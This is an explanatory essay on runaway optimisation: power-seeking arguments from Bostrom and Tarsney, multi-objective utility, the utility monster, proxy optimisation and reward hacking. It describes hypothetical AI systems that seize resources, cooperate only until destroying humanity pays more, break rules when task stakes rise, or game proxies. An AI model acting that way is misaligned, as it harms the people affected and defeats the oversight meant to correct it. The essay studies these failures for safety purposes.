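Bostrom thinks we shouldn't expect an agent to stop at a modest level of resources, even if it has no rivals and its goals don't require many resources, because advanced technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about events on its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to plan better for that planet and protect it. Expanding would also take far fewer of the agent's resources once it could build a self-reproducing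 spaceship, since the copies could carry out all the later launches. Expansion could therefore continue even with steeply declining returns.

This is the ten-hour example on a larger scale. A maximiser will acquire another star system for even a tiny benefit, as long as the benefit exceeds what it gives up to get there. The argument is weaker where expansion takes a lot of resources, and Bostrom says that an agent without efficient ways to acquire or use resources may often find expansion not worth the investment. An agent with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken the available resources.

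Bostrom imagines an agent that could also switch suddenly, as happens at a weight of 1.00. Its only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. A long record of good conduct would show only that cooperation had so far ranked first, not that the agent put any weight on human welfare.

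Tarsney tests the general claim mathematically. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events towards one of at least three final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another and allows any assignment of utilities, except that the agent almost surely cares about something. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over the outcomes.

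Tarsney proves that if one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another does, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the branch with more options. If the wider branch extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. This is because, whichever lottery the agent likes best on the narrower branch, the wider branch includes one that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and a maximiser prefers any improvement, however slight. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the wider branch.

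Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A version of his proof uses four outcomes and two branches. On the first branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. On the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest.

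An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless has an expected utility of 1 on the first branch and 5/6 on the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the second branch, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Easily pleased agents choose the branch that protects them from the worst outcome, while demanding agents choose the one that gives them a better chance of the best. Predicting which branch an agent will see as the more powerful position therefore requires knowing which kind of agent it is.

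For a paperclip maximiser, even a huge number of clips can be worth very little compared with the most it could make. Suppose the most clips anyone could ever make is 10⁴⁰. On a linear scale from 0 for none to 1 for that maximum, a trillion clips is worth 10⁻²⁸. The program would therefore give up a certain trillion clips for any chance of the maximum greater than one in 10²⁸, even if losing the gamble would leave it with none.

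Diminishing returns make the program far less willing to risk what it already has on an attempt to seize everything, though it still takes every extra clip it can get for free. If utility is the logarithm of the number of clips, the worst case is a single clip and the maximum is 10⁴⁰, then a trillion clips (10¹²) already provides 30% of the maximum utility. The program would therefore gamble its trillion only for a better than 30% chance of 10⁴⁰ clips.

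Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not predict much. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would serve nearly any goal. It may be less informative about agents in a world like ours, where grabbing power is risky and even the most powerful have rivals. Bostrom similarly qualifies his argument for unlimited expansion, which is strongest for an agent that faces no serious opposition.

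The results also depend on assumptions that Tarsney doesn't defend. He has not shown that developers will produce agents with anything like random goals, and he is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently optimised agents must maximise expected utility. He also admits that treating money, energy or computing power as helpful for every possible end is a considerable idealisation. These limitations matter little for the paperclip maximiser, because we know its goal and resources plainly help achieve it.

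### Several objectives with diminishing returns

An obvious remedy is to include several objectives in the utility function. Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals pursue many objectives, such as food, water, company and avoiding pain, and that their priorities change with circumstances. They argue that designers should also give AI systems several separate rewards, partly because maximising a single one without restriction is dangerous.

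A second objective with a fixed linear weight stops restraining a program once the stakes of the first objective are high enough. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study an agent that can either complete a task or obey a rule of conduct, such as an assistant that someone has asked to share a confidential document. The agent gives the stakes on each side a fixed weight and chooses by softmax. If it puts any weight on the task, its probability of breaking the rule approaches 1 as the task's stakes rise, even where people would never approve. In their numerical example, the best available weights make the agent more likely than not to break a rule with stakes of 2.5 once the task's stakes exceed 3.4. Putting no weight on the task avoids this, but then the agent completes the task at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it to.

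Linear weights can also make a sensible compromise impossible to select. Suppose a program has three options. The first scores 10 on objective A and 0 on objective B, the second scores 0 on A and 10 on B, and the third scores 4.5 on both. None is worse than another on both objectives. If the weights add up to one, the third option's weighted score is always 4.5, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will select the third. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two scores, or the lower of the two scores, would select it. Vamplew and colleagues make this objection in general terms to the idea that a weighted combination of objectives is enough.

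Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose bending each objective before adding. Their curves are concave, meaning that they flatten out as the score rises, so the sum behaves like a softened version of the rule "improve whatever is doing worst". In the version they favour, called SFELLA, a score x on an objective becomes

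ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 3 then adds about 1.4 to utility, and a loss of 3 subtracts about 19.1. To make up for a loss of 3 on one objective, a program would need a gain of about 194 million on another. This strongly deters such trades, but enough paperclips would still outweigh the loss. In another version, 1 − e^(−x) applies to gains as well, so any gain adds less than 1. A loss of 0.7 subtracts slightly more than 1, so no gain on a single other objective can make up for it.

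Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in simple grid worlds. On three of four tasks, it learned faster than an earlier method that uses a fixed safety threshold, and both reached the same final performance. Agents using such thresholds sometimes stopped doing anything useful when they came too close to the limit. A smooth curve might avoid this. Smith and colleagues say that these small experiments do not comprehensively show that the algorithms can model human preferences safely.

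### Choosing the weights and curves

Somebody still has to decide how much each objective counts. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* notes that the weights in a weighted sum are rarely known in advance and can be hard to justify. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can determine a precise conversion rate between different moral values, but their formula still implies one, and it depends on the units. The formula turns a loss of 3 into a penalty of about 19.1, but if an engineer records the same loss in thousands, as 0.003, the penalty is about 0.003. SFELLA coped relatively well with changes of scale in their tests, but somebody has to choose the scale.

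The engineer also chooses the curve. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards (2024)* describes a soft minimum with an adjustable parameter, which approaches the strict minimum at high settings and the plain average at low ones. In the ten-hour example, maximising the minimum divides the time almost evenly, while maximising the average of 1.01a and b gives it all to A. Setting the parameter therefore determines how far a program may neglect one objective for the sake of another.

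Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, object that some trade-offs should never be allowed. A weighted sum lets a helpful enough answer make up for a breach of privacy, which they think is often the wrong way to treat privacy. They add that methods for handling several objectives usually assume someone has already chosen the objectives and how to trade them off. They want the system to work out which objectives apply in each situation and which are absolute, but someone would have to decide what counts as getting that right.

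Vamplew and colleagues accept that people will not get the trade-offs right the first time. They propose that a system should learn a range of policies suited to different trade-offs and follow the one that best fits its current utility function. A human or AI overseer would then review the results, and the utility function could change in response. Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose software has never weighed an animal's safety against production. If the software keeps these two objectives separate, it can report which trade-off it made, and the people responsible can judge whether it was the one they wanted.

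Brennan and colleagues suggest having the agent learn the trade-offs from experience instead. In their model, an agent that counts how often people reward each action in each situation comes to match those frequencies, and raising the value of the task does not change its choices. But the agent learns whatever its surroundings reward, and later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo what it learned.

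The objection about weights applies at least as strongly to a program with one objective, because its designer has in effect set every other weight to zero. Diminishing returns on each objective make small mistakes in the weights much less harmful, as the ten-hour example showed, but larger mistakes still matter. If someone gives A ten times the weight it should have, A gets about nine of the ten hours.

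## The utility monster, in ethics and in software

The same arithmetic causes trouble in ethics when it is applied to people instead of objectives. Utilitarianism, in its simplest form, is the view that we should do whatever produces the greatest total welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there could be "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism would then seem to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

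### Nozick's argument

The argument has three premises.

1. It makes sense to compare one being's welfare with another's and to add them up.
2. We should distribute resources in whatever way makes the sum largest.
3. One being gains more welfare from every extra unit of resources than anyone else loses by giving it up.

It follows that we should give this being everything. Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable and blamed the second premise. Reason's review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* quotes his view that people have separate lives "and so no one may be sacrificed for others".

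Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, points out that readers may dislike the conclusion for several reasons. It would require a great deal of us and may violate people's rights, but both objections apply to many other cases. The monster case is distinctive because a single being's interests outweigh everyone else's combined.

Suppose there are 100 units of food to divide between 99 ordinary people and one monster. An ordinary person gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of food, and the monster gets 100. Equal shares produce 99 + 100 = 199 units of welfare, while giving the monster all the food produces 10,000. Each unit of food moved from a person to the monster adds 99 to the total, so a rule that maximises total welfare gives the monster all the food.

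As in the ten-hour example, the argument needs only a 1% advantage, not a factor of 100. If nobody ever got full, a utilitarian would give all the food to anyone who enjoyed it 1% more than their neighbours.

Now suppose everyone has diminishing returns. An ordinary person's welfare is ln x, where x is their food, and the monster's is 100 ln m, where m is its food. A little extra food adds as much welfare for the monster as for anyone else when m = 100x, so the monster gets 100/199 of the food, just over half. Everyone else still gets some food, but only about half a unit each, which is half of an equal share.

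Both kinds of curve can also occur in one population. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) describes a monster with modest but constant returns among people whose returns diminish. If the monster gets 2 units of welfare from each unit of food, and the others' welfare is still ln x, food goes first to the people until each has half a unit, and the monster gets the remaining 50.5 units. If the harvest then grows to a million units, the people still get half a unit each and the monster gets the rest. Barta compares this monster to a king who lets his peasants eat, but never enough to satisfy them.

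### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The first premise requires a common scale for welfare, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide one. Dividing the monster's utilities by 100 changes none of its choices. In the example with constant returns, the monster then gets 1 unit of utility from each unit of food, like everyone else, and every division of the food has the same total utility. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Barta quotes, concluded in 1995 that utility theory leaves no room for Nozick's monster, even when the gaps between one person's utilities are meaningful. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, raised the same worry before the theory existed, and Binmore (2009) begins *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* with Bentham's remark that adding one man's happiness to another's is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

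In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to come to the utilitarian's aid. Suppose that everyone's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of a planner who chooses for the whole group. Suppose also that whenever every member of the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Then the planner's utility function must have the form

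W = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ + c

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, β₁ to βₙ are weights and c is a constant.

The proof uses the last assumption, by which the planner's utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two, and the same is true of the planner. The rule that turns the members' utilities into the planner's must therefore preserve midpoints and all other weighted averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

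*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) gives conditions under which the weights are positive and unique. They are all positive if the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. They are unique if, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. But this uniqueness depends on first fixing the scale of each utility function, which is the basis of an objection by the economist Amartya Sen. A planner who gives a weight of 1 to a monster with utility 100x behaves the same as one who gives a weight of 100 to a monster with utility x. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible both with a planner who sacrifices everyone else's welfare to the monster's and with one who treats the monster like anybody else.

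Sen and another economist, John Weymark, also objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong quantity. A person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for money might rise more slowly as she gets richer because she dislikes risk, even if every ducat does her as much good as the last. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) defends Harsanyi. She denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning independent of such utilities, and concludes that on this issue Harsanyi went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Even if she is right about how to measure each person's welfare, the question of how to weight different people's welfare remains open.

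### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to set the weights is to normalise the utilities, that is, to rescale them by a common rule before adding them. The zero-one rule assigns a utility of 0 to everyone's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If the worst outcome is having no food and the best is having all 100 units, then with constant returns each unit adds 0.01 to the utility of whoever receives it, including the monster, so the factor of 100 disappears. It also disappears with diminishing returns, as long as the monster's curve is the same shape as everyone else's, and equal shares are then best.

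The rule can also create a utility monster. Suppose Ann cares about food, music, her friends and much else, and going from no food to all the food covers a tenth of the distance between her worst life and her best. Another being cares only about food. If there are 100 units of food, each adds 0.001 to Ann's utility and 0.01 to the other being's. The other being gets all the food because it has no other interests, which is a strange reason to favour it.

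Hausman argued that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's preferences. Because the rule is unfair, he concluded that welfare can't simply consist in the satisfaction of preferences. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub thinks he fails to show that the rule is the only way. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons could be used against other plausible theories.

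Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise further objections to rules that give everyone's preferences equal weight. A digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Such rules also ignore the emotions by which we usually judge how strongly someone wants something. And powerful agents may see no reason to cooperate if they get no more weight than the powerless. Weights based on bargaining would solve this last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think they come dangerously close to "might makes right".

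If we refused to compare utility between individuals, the utility monster would no longer be a problem, but utilitarianism would be lost too, because there would be no sum to maximise. The refusal would also be hard to follow in practice. A doctor with one dose of morphine has to judge whether one patient's crushed leg hurts more than another's sprained wrist, and she can do that without a formal proof.

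### Maximising the sum

Harsanyi's theorem supports the second premise only if the planner ought to satisfy the axioms. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the planner should. Suppose a planner has one indivisible dose of medicine for two equally sick patients and is indifferent about which gets it. The independence axiom then requires the planner to be indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

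Prioritarians reject the plain sum for a different reason. They think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they give each extra unit of welfare less weight as a being's welfare rises. If the monster gets 100 units of welfare from each unit of food and everyone else gets 1, a planner who adds the square roots of everyone's welfare gives the monster 100/199 of the food, the same as in the example with logarithms. A planner who adds the logarithms of everyone's welfare gives the monster an equal share, because ln(100m) = ln 100 + ln m, where m is the monster's food, and the constant ln 100 is the same however the food is divided.

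A planner who cares only about the worst-off being would give this monster about a hundredth of a unit. But that rule has its own utility monster. Suppose someone is so ill that their welfare is −1, each unit of food raises it by only 0.001, and everyone else has a welfare of 0 without any food. Even all 100 units would raise the sick person's welfare only to −0.9, so they would still be the worst off, and the planner would give them everything. According to Barta, Nozick believed that a similar problem affected the view of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the least advantaged. A program that always works on its worst-performing objective may likewise spend all its time on one that it can hardly improve.

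### Whether a life could be that good

The best-known reply to the third premise comes from Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He argues that if giving the monster all of humanity's resources produced the most happiness, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He says we can't imagine such a life even dimly, so we can't use it to test a moral principle.

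This reply also applies to a monster with only a 1% advantage. If eight billion people start with one unit of resources each and give them all to the monster, its welfare rises to about eight billion times what each of them had, which is still beyond imagination. Barta answers that a monster need only be possible to be a problem for the theory, and that someone may eventually build one.

Parfit then described a second utility monster, one we can imagine. It is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes". With enough of these lives, total well-being exceeds that of ten billion excellent lives, so maximising the total favours the larger population. Most people find this conclusion repugnant, and utilitarians can't object that nobody can picture the case.

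Chappell agrees that there is probably an upper limit to how good a life can be. It would be foolish to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death, which suggests that a hundred years are not worth twice as much as fifty. But suffering has no such limit, so Chappell imagines a "Negative Utility Monster" who can't be killed, lives for as long as we stipulate, and is always in agony. In the example, any share of a pile of unowned resources that would spare a person a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. Giving the monster the whole pile seems plausibly right, even though its interests then outweigh everyone else's.

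Chappell offers two explanations for why Nozick's monster still seems objectionable. Perhaps readers picture a creature with a limited capacity for happiness, in which case feeding everyone to it would reduce total happiness. Or perhaps they are prioritarians, who think the negative monster deserves help because it is so badly off. On the second explanation, Nozick's case is merely an example of a familiar disagreement about how much priority the worst off should have. Chappell notes that prioritarians may have to deal with a "Priority Monster", a being so badly off that the slightest relief to it would justify great harm to everyone else.

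The negative monster refutes the claim that one being's interests can never outweigh those of all others. It is less effective against Nozick's argument, which was about sacrificing people. Chappell sets that issue aside by starting with resources that nobody owns. He still defends the utilitarian view that humanity should give up its last few years to relieve the monster, but grants that this is much less obviously correct.

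### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom claim that some digital minds could be literal utility monsters. An early draft of their paper used the phrase in its abstract, but they came to think it pejorative and replaced it with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They assume that suitably designed software could be conscious, which is controversial.

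Such minds might need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. They might also think thousands of times faster than people, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. And they might feel much more intense pleasure, because an engineer would not be bound by the evolutionary pressures that shaped animals. Those pressures favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as many.

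One of the main arguments in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* is that software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates one mind that outweighs many people with a large number of minds that do so collectively. The objection is fair, since a trillion happy programs resemble Parfit's enormous population more than Nozick's monster, but the distinction makes little difference to a government trying to pay them all a basic income.

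Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this would sacrifice only about 0.01% of the possible total welfare. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. This second estimate depends on human welfare having steeply diminishing returns to resources. If welfare were proportional to resources, a 0.01% share would be worth only 0.01% as much to humans as having everything.

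### The label in software

In 2025 Roland Pihlakas, one of the inventors of the soft maximin rule in the previous section, used "utility monster" to describe a language model that pursues one objective and neglects the rest. He and two colleagues had reported that models sometimes did this in long simulated tasks. A reader objected that the term normally means an agent that gets much more utility from each unit of a resource than anyone else does. Pihlakas agreed to call the phenomenon a "runaway optimiser" instead, but he defended the original label as a generalisation of Nozick's case, in which the competition is between objectives inside a single agent rather than between agents.

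The dispute is easier to settle if we separate three cases and ask which of Nozick's premises each one needs.

| Case | Comparison of welfare between beings | Maximising a sum | Larger gains than others' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A being that gains more welfare than others lose, such as Nozick's monster | Needed | Needed, as a claim about what we ought to do | Needed |
| An agent that gives others no weight, such as the paperclip maximiser | Not needed | Not needed, since it has only its own goal | Not needed |
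| One term that dominates a weighted sum inside an agent | Not needed, though the objectives need a common scale | Needed, as a description of how the agent chooses | Needed, but only in the units of the sum |

A paperclip maximiser is morally the opposite of a utility monster. It would demolish a hospital for one more clip, and the patients would lose far more than anyone gained. The program itself may have no welfare, in which case it would gain nothing. Nobody has a duty to help it, so utilitarians can condemn it without difficulty.

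Pihlakas's usage is more accurate. A program that maximises 1.01a + b spends all its time on A for the same reason that a utilitarian gives all the food to someone who enjoys it 1% more. Comparing the two terms is also less mysterious than comparing two people's enjoyment, because both terms belong to one utility function and the agent's own choices reveal how it trades them off. But Nozick's complaint about separate lives no longer applies, because a neglected goal, such as making nuts, is not a person who can be wronged.

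Pihlakas also found it odd that a creature could benefit from eating forever, and compared Nozick's monster to someone with an eating disorder. An assistant that keeps overfeeding a person would harm the person it was trying to help. This danger is real, but "utility monster" is a poor label for it, because Nozick's monster by definition benefits from every unit it consumes, while the extra food here benefits nobody. "Runaway optimiser" describes the case without suggesting that anyone is better off.

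The problem of normalisation does carry over. Suppose engineers score a warehouse robot on speed and safety, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. In their tests, speed ranges from 10 to 100 parcels an hour and the safety score ranges from 98 to 99, so one point of safety is worth 90 parcels an hour. If they add a single test with a safety score of 0, the safety range widens and the same point is worth only about 0.9 parcels an hour. The robot will then take risks that it would previously have avoided, even though its objectives haven't changed.

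Sometimes a program's objective is a sum of different people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on behalf of many people, and argues that its designers should probably give up any extra term for equality, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind such a term. In such a program, the choice of scale alone could let one person's interests crowd out everyone else's, and Nozick's complaint would apply in full. The designers could at least correct the scale by changing the weights, but no one could adjust away the difference if a being really did enjoy things a hundred times as much as we do.

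## What happens to the things a metric leaves out

Designers can weight only the things they remember to include. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that if a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* explains that he was worried about systems that make excellent decisions by the standard of an imperfect utility function, not about machines becoming conscious.

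Russell was right to say "often", because optimising a metric doesn't always change the things it leaves out. A program that ranks news articles by clicks would gain nothing by changing the colour of the office carpet, since the carpet doesn't affect clicks. Problems arise when an omitted thing uses resources that the program could use for its objective.

### A website that counts clicks

Suppose a website has 100 units of effort to divide between attracting clicks and improving its articles. If it spends c units on clicks and q on quality, its value to its owner is √c + √q. The owner can't easily measure quality, so she has a program maximise c alone. Here c is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants.

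The site starts with 20 units of effort on each and 60 unspent. Suppose the program uses the spare effort first and takes effort from quality only when that runs out.

| Effort on clicks (the proxy) | Effort on quality | Unspent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 8.94 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 11.54 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

For the first 60 units, the proxy and the true value rise together. After that, the program takes each further unit for clicks from quality. The first unit it takes adds about 0.056 to the true value through clicks and removes about 0.112 through quality. The proxy keeps rising at the same rate, so the owner cannot tell from her reports that the program has started to do harm. An even split between clicks and quality would have been worth 14.14.

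Quality ends at its extreme value of zero, as Russell's claim predicts, but the site is still worth more than at the start. How bad the outcome is depends on how much value is lost when quality reaches zero. If the true value were ln c + ln q, it would start at 5.99 and rise to 7.38 when the spare effort ran out. It would then fall to 4.60 with one unit of effort left on quality and to about zero with a hundredth of a unit, and it would keep falling without limit as quality approached zero. Requiring at least 5 units of effort on quality would leave the final value at 6.16, slightly higher than at the start.

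### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A shared constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world in small steps to increase the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

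Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have converged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome is not necessarily bad, since people can be quite comfortable with some attributes at their floors.

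The second theorem gives a condition under which it is bad. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because the person gains less and less from the attributes that the robot keeps raising. If the condition holds, a robot optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The logarithmic website behaves this way. The condition is also necessary for such a guarantee. If the site's value were c + q and quality could fall without limit, the program could swap quality for clicks forever without lowering the total.

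Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, which lowers the total to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

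Levine uses a similar example, in which a company wants its recommender to benefit users but measures the time they spend on the platform. An article that leaves someone angry or misinformed can then score well because it holds their attention.

### When the omitted things survive

These results depend heavily on the shared constraint. If the website's owner had put 50 units into a separate fund that only editors could spend, the program could have raised clicks no further than 50, and quality would have been safe even though the proxy left it out.

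An omitted attribute is also safer if it helps the program achieve its objective. Suppose readers stop clicking on rubbish, so that clicks are proportional to c × q. A program that maximises clicks will then split the effort evenly, which is also best for the owner. A newspaper whose readers cancel when the reporting gets worse is in roughly this position, but a site that depends on first-time visitors from a search engine may not be.

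The program also needs enough control to reach the extreme. If it can move only ten units of effort a year, and someone checks the articles every January, it won't get close. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to real systems. The concern is reasonable, because the theorems describe where optimisation ends up, and real programs usually stop well before that point.

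Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies relax the same assumptions. If the robot must hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the website example, the robot would use the 60 spare units and stop at a value of 13.42. However, it is difficult to tell a robot to preserve many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to let people change the proxy as they go. This isn't enough if the robot can waste resources, because it could then destroy a lot of quality for a tiny gain in clicks before anyone reacted. If the robot lowers an omitted attribute only when that helps the proxy, the person can choose a proxy made of the attributes that matter most at the moment. Utility then rises for a while, and the person must change the proxy before it stops rising.

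Combining the two remedies works best in theory. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes that matter most and least per unit of resource, and the system holds the rest fixed. In the recommender example, the designers could have the system maximise revenue plus diversity, which brings both to about 5.24, and then engagement plus well-being, which brings both to about 4.74. The total is then 19.97, almost the best possible, though neither proxy contained more than two of the four attributes. But this works only if the designers know how much each attribute matters, the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and it doesn't interfere when they change its objective.

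### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general observation that proxies become unreliable under optimisation pressure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

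- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If exam results depend equally on skill and luck, someone who scores 30 points above average is probably only about 15 points above average in skill.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. A 300-word answer may usually be better than a 50-word one, but a 30,000-word answer is not better still.
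- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Good articles get shared a lot, and paying people to share a bad article doesn't improve it.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the metric. Once a search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, spammers build pages full of links.

The website's failure was mostly extremal, since clicks were a good guide to value until the spare effort ran out. The relationship between the two then changed, so a better estimate of it from the earlier period would not have helped the owner.

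### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

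They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the others is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which is worth more. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is unhackable, provided that the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

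That proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic on half of all days above cleaning only the kitchen every day, scoring them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

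The reason is that expected reward is linear. It is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for taking the action in that situation multiplied by how often the policy does so. If two such sums don't rank the policies identically and neither is constant, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In the cleaning example, the robot could clean the attic slightly more often and the kitchen much less often. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't prevent this.

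Skalse and colleagues show that when the robot has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because the result fails when the policies differ along a single line, such as when they differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic. Every reward then rises, falls or stays flat along that line, so any two rewards that aren't flat must rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

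The same paper extends the impossibility result from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. A program can have exactly the right utility function and still choose badly because its model of the world ranks two policies in the wrong order. The paper shows that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For finite sets of policies there is no guarantee like the one for rewards, though the paper finds a limit on how far ahead a program can plan before serious misrankings become possible. So adding every missing term to the utility function would not make a powerful optimiser safe if its probabilities were wrong.

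Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is conservative. It counts a proxy as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the proxy but lower the true reward, however small the harm and even if training would never find the switch. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think a definition should capture realistic cases, since designers of complex tasks nearly always get the reward somewhat wrong. Their definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy.

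The two definitions give different results for the original website. It is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because moving from 80 units on clicks to 100 raises the proxy and lowers the true value. But if the reference policy is the starting point, it isn't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the final value of 10 is still above the starting value of 8.94. The logarithmic website is hackable under both definitions. The later definition is more useful for deciding whether to switch a program on, but the earlier one is more useful for deciding when to switch it off, because the owner who stopped at 80 units would have kept a good deal of value that the program went on to destroy.

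### Measuring overoptimisation

By 2022, many experiments had shown that optimising a proxy can backfire. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect rewards for several simulated environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

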